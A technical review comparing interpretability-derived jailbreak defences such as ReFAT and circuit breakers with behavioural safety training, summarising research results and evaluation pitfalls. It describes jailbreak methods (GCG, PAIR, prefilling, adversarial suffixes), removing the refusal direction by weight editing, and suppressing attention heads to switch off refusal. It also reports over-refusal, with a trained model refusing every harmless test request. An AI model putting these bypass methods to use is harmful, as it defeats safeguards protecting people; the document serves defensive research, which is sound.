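# Jailbreak defences built on interpretability compared with behavioural safety training

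## The two kinds of defence and how they are scored

Developers train large language models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. There are two main kinds of defence against jailbreaks. In behavioural safety training, engineers give the model prompts, compare its replies with the ones they want, and adjust its weights to reduce the loss, a number that depends only on the output text. Interpretability-derived defences, named after the study of what neural networks compute internally, also use the model's internal representations, either in the training signal or in a check that runs while the model answers.

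There are reasons to expect that understanding why a jailbreak works can provide robustness that training on good answers does not. Models are usually aligned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between replies to steer training. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that this improves surface behaviour but gives limited insight into whether the model has taken on the intended values or merely imitates them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful capabilities rather than removing them. A new phrasing might then get past the suppression, and a defence built on the model's internals might work where one built on wording fails. However,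 a harmful answer is text, and it is possible that training against enough strong attacks produces the right internal fix without anybody understanding it.

### Defences trained on output text

In refusal training, a straightforward form of behavioural safety training, engineers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable. Sheshadri and colleagues use a common version whose loss has two terms. The "toward" term raises the probability of the refusal, and the "away" term lowers the probability of a harmful answer to the same request. Neither term changes the requests, so the model is trained to refuse plainly worded requests, although jailbreaks often disguise them.

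Adversarial fine-tuning puts an attacker into the training. The general form comes from work on image classifiers, and Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x the prompt, y the desired reply, δ an alteration of the prompt and 𝓛 the loss. The inner part searches the set T(x) of permitted alterations for the one that increases the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite that alteration. For language models, the inner search usually looks for an alteration that produces one particular harmful reply instead. The methods below differ mainly in T(x), which defines what the attacker inside the training loop may alter.

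In R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), the attacker alters the text of the prompt. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, keep a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step they draw eight, re-optimise them against the current model, and then apply the toward and away terms, plus an ordinary loss on helpful conversations to keep the model useful. The pool saves time, because their attack takes about twenty minutes on one A100 GPU to produce a single prompt from scratch for a model with seven billion parameters. Even with the pool, training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

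A model first turns each token, a word or fragment of a word, into a vector of numbers called an embedding. CAT, the continuous adversarial training method of Xhonneux and colleagues, shifts these vectors within a small radius and leaves the tokens unchanged. Gradient steps work directly on vectors, whereas a search over tokens has to try discrete combinations, and the whole training run uses about 299 times less computation than R2D2's. The loss still measures only the output text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor called MixAT, which adds back some token-level attacks with a running time comparable to CAT's.

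After the embeddings come the layers. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a network computes while it processes text. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its contribution to a running sum called the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{h}^{(l)} = \mathbf{h}^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(l)} + \mathbf{m}^{(l)}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}$ is the activation of a given token after layer l. The term **a** comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and **m** comes from a small feed-forward network. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs this stream. Sheshadri and colleagues chose four evenly spaced layers, capped the size of the change at each, and altered only the positions that hold the prompt. Their jailbreak experiments combine LAT with refusal training and embedding perturbations, so the results show the combined effect.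 An earlier version, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), did not target a particular harmful reply and was meant for failures that developers have no examples of.

CAT and LAT are hard to classify as either kind of defence. They perturb the model's internal representations during training, but they don't use any specific finding about what those representations encode. A numerical search produces the perturbation, and the loss depends only on the model's reply.

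### The refusal direction

The finding that matters most for the interpretability side concerns a single vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 13 open chat models and recorded their activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then subtracted one average from the other, a technique called difference-in-means:

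$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x)$$

The result points from the average harmless activation towards the average harmful one, and researchers call it the refusal direction or the refusal feature. The formula yields one vector for each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues look only at positions after the end of the instruction, where the model is about to begin its reply. For each model, they keep the vector that best suppresses refusal when they remove it from the activations and best induces refusal when they add it, with little other change to the model's behaviour. Removing the vector, which researchers call ablation, means subtracting from each activation its component along that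 vector.

The method varies from paper to paper. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate vector for every layer and measures it at the last token of the user's turn. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses difference-in-means, but between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it did not. This differs slightly from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, since a model can refuse a harmless request and answer a harmful one.

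The single refusal direction may also be a simplification, useful for controlling refusal but poor at describing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differ. Those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

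### How much interpretability a defence uses

Interpretability-derived defences differ a good deal in how much they owe to interpretability, and it helps to sort them into three grades.

Training that bases its perturbation on a diagnosis ranks highest. The only clear case among the well-known defences is ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training). Yu and colleagues first used measurements to argue that quite different jailbreaks all work by weakening the refusal direction. They then trained models to refuse while that direction is missing. Because the finding identifies what to perturb, engineers don't need to search for it. The loss is still the same as in refusal training, which measures output text.

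Defences in the second grade apply the training loss to the activations themselves but need no account of why jailbreaks succeed. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces circuit breakers, which push the activations on harmful text away from their original values and hold those on ordinary text in place. The developers' general view is that refusal training blocks entry to a set of harmful internal states but leaves those states connected to one another. The method's appeal, however, is that it should work without anyone knowing how an attacker reached those states. Activation consistency training (ACT), also in this grade, trains a model to have the same activations on a jailbreak prompt as on the plain request inside it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares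 ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains only for the same output.

The remaining defences act at run time. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, and a developer can use it to stop an answer as soon as the probe flags it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that individual features correspond to recognisable concepts that a developer can monitor or adjust. Steering adds a vector to the activations, or removes one, while the model answers. These tools vary widely in how much understanding they require, and a probe can work well even when nobody knows what it detects.

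| Method | What training alters | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | nothing | output text |
| R2D2 | tokens of the prompt | output text |
| CAT | input embeddings | output text |
| LAT | activations, by numerical search | output text |
| ReFAT | activations, by removing the refusal direction | output text |
| BCT | wording around the request | output text |
| ACT | wording around the request | activations |
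| Circuit breakers | nothing | activations |

Two pairs in the table are the most useful for comparing the two kinds of defence, because most other pairs differ in several ways at once. LAT and ReFAT both perturb activations and compute the loss on the output text. They differ mainly in whether the perturbation comes from a search or from an interpretability finding. BCT and ACT start from the same pairs of prompts but differ in where they apply the loss.

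### Are circuit breakers adversarial training?

Researchers disagree about how to classify these defences, most sharply over circuit breakers. Andy Zou and colleagues present circuit breakers as an alternative to both refusal training and adversarial training. Zou said in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* that "it's not adversarial training, we don't train against any attack." Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, nevertheless classify the method as "training against existing attacks". They group it with two defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material that a model processes, and write that all three defences generate adversarial examples and include them in training.

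Zou and colleagues have the stronger case on the training data. Their set for triggering the circuit breakers consists of harmful text. For models that already refuse well, they keep the harmful replies but remove the requests that led to them, so that the model's own refusals do not interfere. The training therefore uses the outputs an attacker wants, without searching for prompts that would produce them. However, the team did use attacks to choose its training settings, which it tested on static attack prompts from the validation part of HarmBench.

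But Nasr and colleagues also group defences by whether the training examples stay fixed. They conclude from image classifiers that training has given meaningful robustness only when it re-optimises the attack inside the training loop, and then only against the range of attacks used there. Circuit breakers therefore belong with the fixed-data methods, unlike R2D2, CAT and LAT. If a strong attack defeats circuit breakers, the cause could be their use of activations or their fixed training set, and we can't tell which from the attack result alone.

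It is also unclear whether circuit breakers count as interpretability. Zou's talk contrasts a "top-down" approach, which studies patterns of activity across populations of neurons, with the "bottom-up" tracing of individual neurons and circuits, usually called mechanistic interpretability. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary from the top-down camp, argues that safety can make progress without mechanistic understanding. If that is right, good scores for circuit breakers would support the use of internal representations but would be weak evidence that knowing why jailbreaks work is useful. ReFAT is the cleaner test of whether that knowledge is useful.

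### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Nearly all the evidence comes as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a single harmful behaviour y as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where the attack g produces N prompts $x_i$, the model f answers each with up to T tokens, and the judge c returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Every symbol in the formula is a choice that can move the result. An ASR belongs to a model, an attack, a judge and a set of requests together, and figures from papers that differ in any of these do not line up.

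HarmBench, the benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues released along with this definition, provides 510 harmful behaviours and a fixed procedure for testing models on them. Its judge is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model that they fine-tuned for the purpose. The judge counts an answer as harmful if it is a clear attempt to comply, even if, for example, the code in it does not run, because the benchmark is meant to measure compliance separately from capability. The same paper introduced R2D2, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the benchmark as tightly coupled with training methods like R2D2. Several HarmBench researchers, including Zou, later developed circuit breakers. These connections are a reason to want tests by people who have not developed a competing defence, though they do not make the results wrong.

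Other judges define a successful attack differently. StrongREJECT is an automated grader designed to avoid crediting attacks that did not really work, but when Sheshadri and colleagues checked a version of it by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful were false positives. Arditi and colleagues report two separate scores, one based on whether the reply contains stock refusal phrases and the other on whether a safety classifier labels it harmful. The two scores can disagree, since a model may produce harmless nonsense without using a refusal phrase. Yu and colleagues average the verdicts of three judges, while Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because an automated judge is itself a model that an attack can fool.

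A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so defences are also scored on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest is a standard set of such requests. Over-refusal results also depend on the test set-up. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that earlier evaluations used the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is in a conversation, for the safety tests but not for the tests of usefulness, a difference that real users don't encounter. When the template was used throughout, the R2D2 model often refused 40 harmless questions phrased in the style of HarmBench, which showed that part of its apparent robustness was reluctance to answer anything that sounded like its training data.

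### What the attacker may see and do

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, internal states and gradients, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Nasr and colleagues split black-box access into two levels. At the first, the attacker can send prompts and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens, while at the second the attacker sees only the finished text.

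A few attacks recur throughout the literature. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is an automated, compute-intensive white-box attack, with a standard run taking 500 steps of 512 queries each. PAIR needs only black-box access and uses a second language model to revise the prompt. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that it takes an average of 34 seconds and about three cents per success. AutoDAN evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, which is possible with any open-weight model and some commercial ones. Embedding attacks are white-box and alter the input vectors directly, so no typed prompt could reproduce them. Zou and colleagues include one as an unrealistically strong test.

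The distinction between static and adaptive attacks best explains why published results disagree. A static attack is fixed in advance, often as a list of prompts that once worked on some other model. An adaptive attack is optimised against the defended model itself. Running GCG afresh on a model with circuit breakers adapts the attack to the new weights, but it remains a generic attack with a set budget. Nasr and colleagues call for a stronger attacker, who knows how the defence works, changes the method to suit it, and has plenty of computing power. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on a GPU cluster offers no real security. They also point out that even when a strong attack fails, this does not prove the defence robust. A low ASR is therefore better evidence of robustness when the attack was stronger.

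## What experiments on activations say about jailbreaks and defences

ReFAT is based on the claim that jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal direction. If jailbreaks can also work in other ways, training a model to refuse without that direction prepares it for only some of them. Researchers have tested the claim by measuring activations during jailbreaks and by changing those activations to see whether refusal returns.

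### From one direction to a shared mechanism

Arditi and colleagues first showed that the direction controls refusal. They gave 100 harmful requests to 13 models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refuse nearly all such requests, but when the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token position, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga.

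A model may still be able to refuse without this direction. Arditi and colleagues also removed the direction permanently by editing the weights, which takes white-box access and, for a model with 70 billion parameters, less than $5 of computing. On HarmBench, the edited Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but to only 4.4% with the default one. With that prompt, Llama-2 could evidently still prevent most harmful answers without the direction. The edited Qwen models were about as vulnerable with a system prompt as without one.

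Neither experiment involved a jailbreak prompt. Arditi and colleagues' evidence on jailbreaks is more limited. They tested one adversarial suffix, a string that an attacker appends to a request, on one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Across 128 harmful requests, the suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The team traced the drop to attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part. The eight heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The researchers call this analysis preliminary and add that their "refusal direction" might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

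Yu and colleagues turned this single case into a general claim. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of human-written jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using 400 HarmBench requests. For each attack A, they kept the set D of requests on which it succeeded and computed the average change it made to the activations at each layer:

$$\mathbf{s}_A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(A(x)) - \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x)\Big]$$

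They then measured the cosine similarity between this shift and the reversed refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In every layer except the earliest, all four attacks moved the activations against the refusal direction far more than would be expected by chance.

Later work with other methods supports this pattern. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that similarity to the refusal direction falls markedly on jailbreak prompts, and builds a second defence on that finding. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones and applied them to seven jailbreak methods on five models. The attacks moved the representations of harmful prompts towards those of safe ones. They also suppressed components that promote refusal and amplified components that promote agreement.

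A shift in activations that accompanies successful attacks does not necessarily explain why they succeed. Yu and colleagues averaged only over attacks that worked, so their measurement does not show whether failed attacks shift the activations less. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), successful jailbreaks lowered a harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt in most of the models tested, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. But the types of jailbreak that lowered it most did not have the highest attack success rates, which suggests that suppressing the signal is not the whole mechanism.

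Yu and colleagues' causal experiment is more persuasive. They ran the successful jailbreak prompts again, but reset the activations' component along the refusal direction to its average value on the original, undisguised requests:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \bar{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ is the average component that replaces the prompt's own. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks, with no observed loss in text quality. So on these models, these attacks depended on a low component along the refusal direction.

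The experiment shows that restoring the direction is enough to block the attacks, but not that the attacks work only by lowering it. Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding the direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so raising it might also override an attack that worked mainly in some other way.

### Is removing the direction close to the worst case?

Yu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that removing the direction approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could apply to the activations. If so, interpretability would directly provide the perturbation that LAT uses many gradient steps to search for.

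Researchers took requests that each model refused and added 100 vectors of equal length to its activations, one at a time. One was the refusal direction and the other 99 were random. They ranked the vectors by their effect on a safety score and reported that refusal directions taken from the last few layers came close to the worst case.

The printed formulas have a sign problem. The score is

$$z = \frac{\log p(y_r \mid H)}{\log p(y_c \mid H)}$$

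where H stands for the activations, $y_r$ for a refusal and $y_c$ for a compliant reply. Yu and colleagues treat a high score as safe. But logarithms of probabilities are negative, so this ratio rises as refusal becomes less likely. If the refusal has a probability of 0.5 and the compliant reply 0.01, z is about 0.15. Swap the two probabilities and z is about 6.6. The ranking formula also adds the refusal direction to the activations, whereas an attack would subtract it. The two slips cancel in an awkward way: as printed, the direction would rank high because it makes refusal more likely. The test described in the text needs the difference between the two logarithms, and a subtraction. The researchers may well have run that version, but the published equations do not settle it.

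Even the corrected test would provide little evidence about the worst case, because random vectors are a weak baseline. The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any chosen direction, and the best of 99 would reach only about 0.04. Almost any vector with a real effect on refusal should outperform them. A fair test would compare the refusal direction with an optimised perturbation of the same size.

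In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, and compared them with difference-in-means directions from the same layers. Removing either kind of direction entirely was about equally effective at producing harmful answers. When the researchers instead subtracted a fixed amount of each direction, the optimised directions did better on average, even though they had not been optimised for subtraction.

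So difference-in-means finds a strong direction but not the strongest one. The search was also limited to a single direction for all prompts, while LAT can fit a different perturbation to each prompt and may do even more damage. The claim that ReFAT approximates the worst case lacks good support, but ReFAT might still work well, since a reasonably strong perturbation that takes little compute to find can be useful in training.

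### Several routes to refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for cones, which are regions where every direction controls refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the 256 directions they sampled from each cone had little effect. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller Qwen models did.

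The directions in a cone could still all reflect one mechanism. Even directions at right angles can affect each other, because later layers mix them, and the team saw this happen. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's similarity to the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still controlled refusal, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-in-means direction.

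The additional directions matter for defences because prompts can affect them. The researchers used GCG to find suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions and jailbroke the model on 36% of requests. A model trained to refuse without the usual direction could therefore still be jailbroken by suppressing another.

The effect of removing a direction also depends on the prompts used to compute it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured how often removing a direction turned a refusal into a non-refusal, on a pool of mixed requests. Removing a direction computed from one set of safety refusals changed 12.5% of the refused prompts to non-refusals in Qwen-7B, 14.1% in Llama-3-8B and only 1.8% in Gemma-2-9B. With a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 refusal categories, the figures were 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The low figures for single categories are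 hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement elsewhere that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. The result for the mixture is easier to interpret, and suggests that the categories share a large component that a narrow set of prompts captures poorly.

Yu and colleagues found a related gap in their defence, ReFAT. Some GCG attacks still worked on Llama-3-8B after ReFAT, often when the model answered in another language or an informal dialect. They had computed the refusal direction with ordinary English instructions, and they recommend a more varied set.

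### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The "refusal direction" could represent either the decision to refuse or the recognition that a request is harmful. The difference-in-means formula can't separate the two, because in its data the harmful requests are also the ones that models refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent them separately. Steering along their harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the instruction to be harmful.

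The two signals are also strongest at different positions. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the positions of the instruction and refusal at the positions after it. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model continues to represent the request as harmful. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues noticed that their adversarial suffix heavily suppressed the refusal direction, which seemed to conflict with earlier work that found such suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if they concern different signals.

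*HARC* (2026), which proposes a defence that couples the two signals, is the most direct challenge to a universal mechanism. It compares three attacks at the positions of the prompt:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | intact | suppressed |
| PAIR | pushed below zero | active |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed |

PAIR allows a direct comparison because it was also one of the four attacks that Yu and colleagues studied. They found that it moved activations against the refusal direction, while the *HARC* measurements show refusal active and harmfulness reversed. Most likely, Yu and colleagues' vector, which compares harmful with harmless requests at a single token, contains some of each signal. An attack that made a request look harmless would then register as an attack on "refusal". If so, their measurements are still valid, but the single mechanism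 is partly a result of how they defined the direction.

With DAN and PAIR, both signals came back strongly once the model was writing its harmful answer. By then the prompt had already committed the model to complying, and the refusal signal came too late to change the answer. A defence could use this late signal by reading activations during the answer instead of checking only the prompt.

### Harmful features that persist under attack

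If a jailbreak leaves signs of harm inside the model, a defence might be able to use them. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for these signs in individual attention heads. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and kept only pairs of prompts in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version. From about 10,000 attack samples, this left 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

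The team took the refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it backwards to measure how much each earlier head contributed to it. They then compared the distribution of each head's contribution on harmless, harmful and jailbroken prompts, using the overlap between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share nothing. A head counted as relevant if its distributions for harmful and harmless prompts had an overlap below 0.5. Most of the relevant heads behaved similarly with and without a jailbreak. The attacks weakened 21 heads in Llama-3 and 20 in Llama-2, mostly in the first four layers, and strengthened 17 others in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2, mostly in the middle layers.

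Yin and colleagues next suppressed eight of the weakened heads on plain harmful requests, and attack success rose from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a small part of the model can therefore switch off refusal. The researchers do not claim that real attacks work only this way, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that different attacks on Llama-2 weaken different important heads.

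Activations described as "robust" to jailbreaks still weaken under attack. In Llama-2, the average strength of the middle-layer heads fell 44%, from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 on jailbroken ones. In Llama-3, it fell 28%. Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced the remaining activation by a further 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, so these heads account for only part of it.

The surviving signals can still help detect harmful prompts. The team built a detector that reads them without any training and tested it on ten sets of prompts. They scored it by macro-F1, which averages performance on harmful and harmless prompts, with a maximum of 1. On Llama-3-8B the detector averaged 0.888, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for WildGuard, a classifier trained for the task. On Gemma-2B it raised the average from 0.470 to 0.853. But on Llama-2-7B, one of the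 two models in the study of attention heads, it scored 0.797 on HarmBench's adversarial prompts, compared with 0.832 for the model's own refusals. All ten sets were static, so the tests didn't measure how the detector performs when an attacker also tries to suppress the surviving signals.

The findings on persistence complicate the diagnosis behind ReFAT, but they also suggest why the method could work. ReFAT trains a model to refuse without the refusal direction, which can succeed only if the model has other information that a request is harmful. If one direction carried all of that information, removing it would make harmful and harmless requests indistinguishable, and the training would either fail or make the model refuse everything. There is evidence of separate harmfulness signals and of attention heads that stay active under attack, so the model could plausibly learn to refuse only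 harmful requests.

### What adversarial training does to refusal inside the model

Behavioural safety training changes activations too, because any change to the weights does. The question is whether training on outputs stops refusal from depending on one fragile direction, as ReFAT aims to do.

In one small study, LAT made refusal more concentrated, although the researchers had expected its perturbations to spread refusal over more directions. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings, and one trained with the earlier, untargeted form of LAT at the fourth layer. The researchers applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the differences between activations on paired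 harmful and harmless prompts. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with about 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained model.

A concentrated refusal signal is easier to remove. The researchers computed each model's own refusal direction, removed it, and tested the model on 520 harmful requests. The embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of them, the original model 20.4% and the LAT model 16.9%. The confidence intervals for the last two overlap, so the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that LAT helped. LAT did help when the direction came from the original model, but an adaptive attacker would get around that advantage by computing the direction from the defended model itself.

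Yu and colleagues obtained a somewhat better result for LAT with the later, targeted version on Llama-3-8B. Removing the direction gave an attack success rate of 53.3% on the original model, 45.0% after LAT and 36.5% after CAT. In both studies, perturbing embeddings protected the model against this intervention better than perturbing deeper activations, which is surprising if training closer to the refusal mechanism is supposed to work better. Adversarial training also doesn't always beat plain refusal training against this intervention. On Gemma-7B, Yu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 44.2% after refusal training and 64.4% after CAT.

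In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked one Mistral-7B model through 500 steps of R2D2 training. They gave the comparison model ordinary fine-tuning on helpful conversations with no refusal data, so the comparison shows what R2D2 adds to chat training but not how it compares with refusal training. At several checkpoints, they replayed a fixed set of GCG prompts, measured refusals on the harmless requests in XSTest, and had three people rate answers to 60 everyday prompts. At three checkpoints, they also used GCG to generate new attack prompts against the current weights.

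| R2D2 training step | ASR, fixed GCG | ASR, fresh GCG | Refusals on XSTest | Clearly helpful answers | Best layer for the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | not tested | 100% | 0% | 24 |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 23 |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | 100% | not reported | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15.0% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 0 |

The early checkpoints blocked every attack because the model was useless. It refused every harmless request in XSTest and gave no helpful answers. As it became more helpful, the attacks began to work again. The fixed prompts made the later checkpoints look much safer than they were. At step 250, fresh attacks succeeded about twelve times as often as the fixed prompts. By step 500, fresh attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time, close to the fixed prompts' 57.8% success rate on the comparison model. These two figures come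 from different tests, but they give little reason for confidence in the final R2D2 model.

Lan and colleagues looked for the layer and token position where a difference-in-means direction best controlled refusal without changing the output on safe prompts much. The best layer stayed near 24 through step 100 and had moved to layer 0 by step 250. A single dimension still accounted for at least 90% of the signal's strength, so the signal had not spread over more dimensions. The amount of movement did not explain robustness either. R2D2 was more robust to the fixed attacks, but by one measure its refusal directions rotated by only up to 43 degrees, compared with up to 53 degrees in the comparison model.

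Refusal itself probably did not move to layer 0, though. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, removing the refusal direction made models refuse less. But when Lan and colleagues removed the three main directions at the best layer of the step-500 model, refusals on XSTest rose from 22.8% to 96.8%, success with the fixed attacks fell from 25.0% to zero, and helpfulness fell sharply. This seems to have damaged something the model needs to recognise a safe request, rather than removed a refusal signal. The search rule may also have favoured layer 0 because it excluded directions that disturbed safe prompts too much. Late-layer directions excluded for this reason could still distinguish harmful from safe prompts.

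Training on outputs thus had deep effects inside this model, but different ones from those ReFAT aims for. Lan and colleagues found no evidence of a second, independent route that would preserve refusal if the first failed. They studied one model with one random seed, so a longer run or a better balance between the losses might produce such a route.

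## Benchmark results for defences trained on internal representations

The reputation of circuit breakers and ReFAT comes from benchmark results that their own developers published in 2024, in which both defences let through far fewer attacks than behavioural safety training did. The models tested had seven or eight billion parameters and are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. They are still the main evidence for the claim that training on internal representations makes models more robust, though the comparison depends heavily on which attacks and baselines were included.

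### How circuit breakers work

Training a model with circuit breakers requires two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. They discarded examples worded too similarly to HarmBench's, to avoid training the model on the benchmark. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before: ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound harmful and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals.

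The method uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, while the other receives LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices that adjust the existing weights. At each step, both copies process a batch from each set, and the training compares their activations at layers 10 and 20 using two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(\mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, \mathbf{h}_{\text{cb}}(x_s)\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{cb}}(x_r) \big\rVert_2$$

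The rerouting loss, $\mathcal{L}_s$, is the ReLU of the cosine similarity between the original and new activations on harmful text $x_s$. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so once the activations are at right angles, the loss is zero and stops pushing them further apart. The retain loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$, is the distance between the original and new activations on text $x_r$ from the retain set.

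The weights on the two losses change during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. The rerouting loss has all the weight at the start, and each loss has a weight of α/2 by the end, so training disrupts the harmful activations first and puts more emphasis on protecting everything else later. The run took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one A100, far less than R2D2 needed.

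These losses do not specify what the model should write instead of a harmful answer. Under attack, a model with circuit breakers often begins to comply and then produces meaningless text, which makes its answers harder to score.

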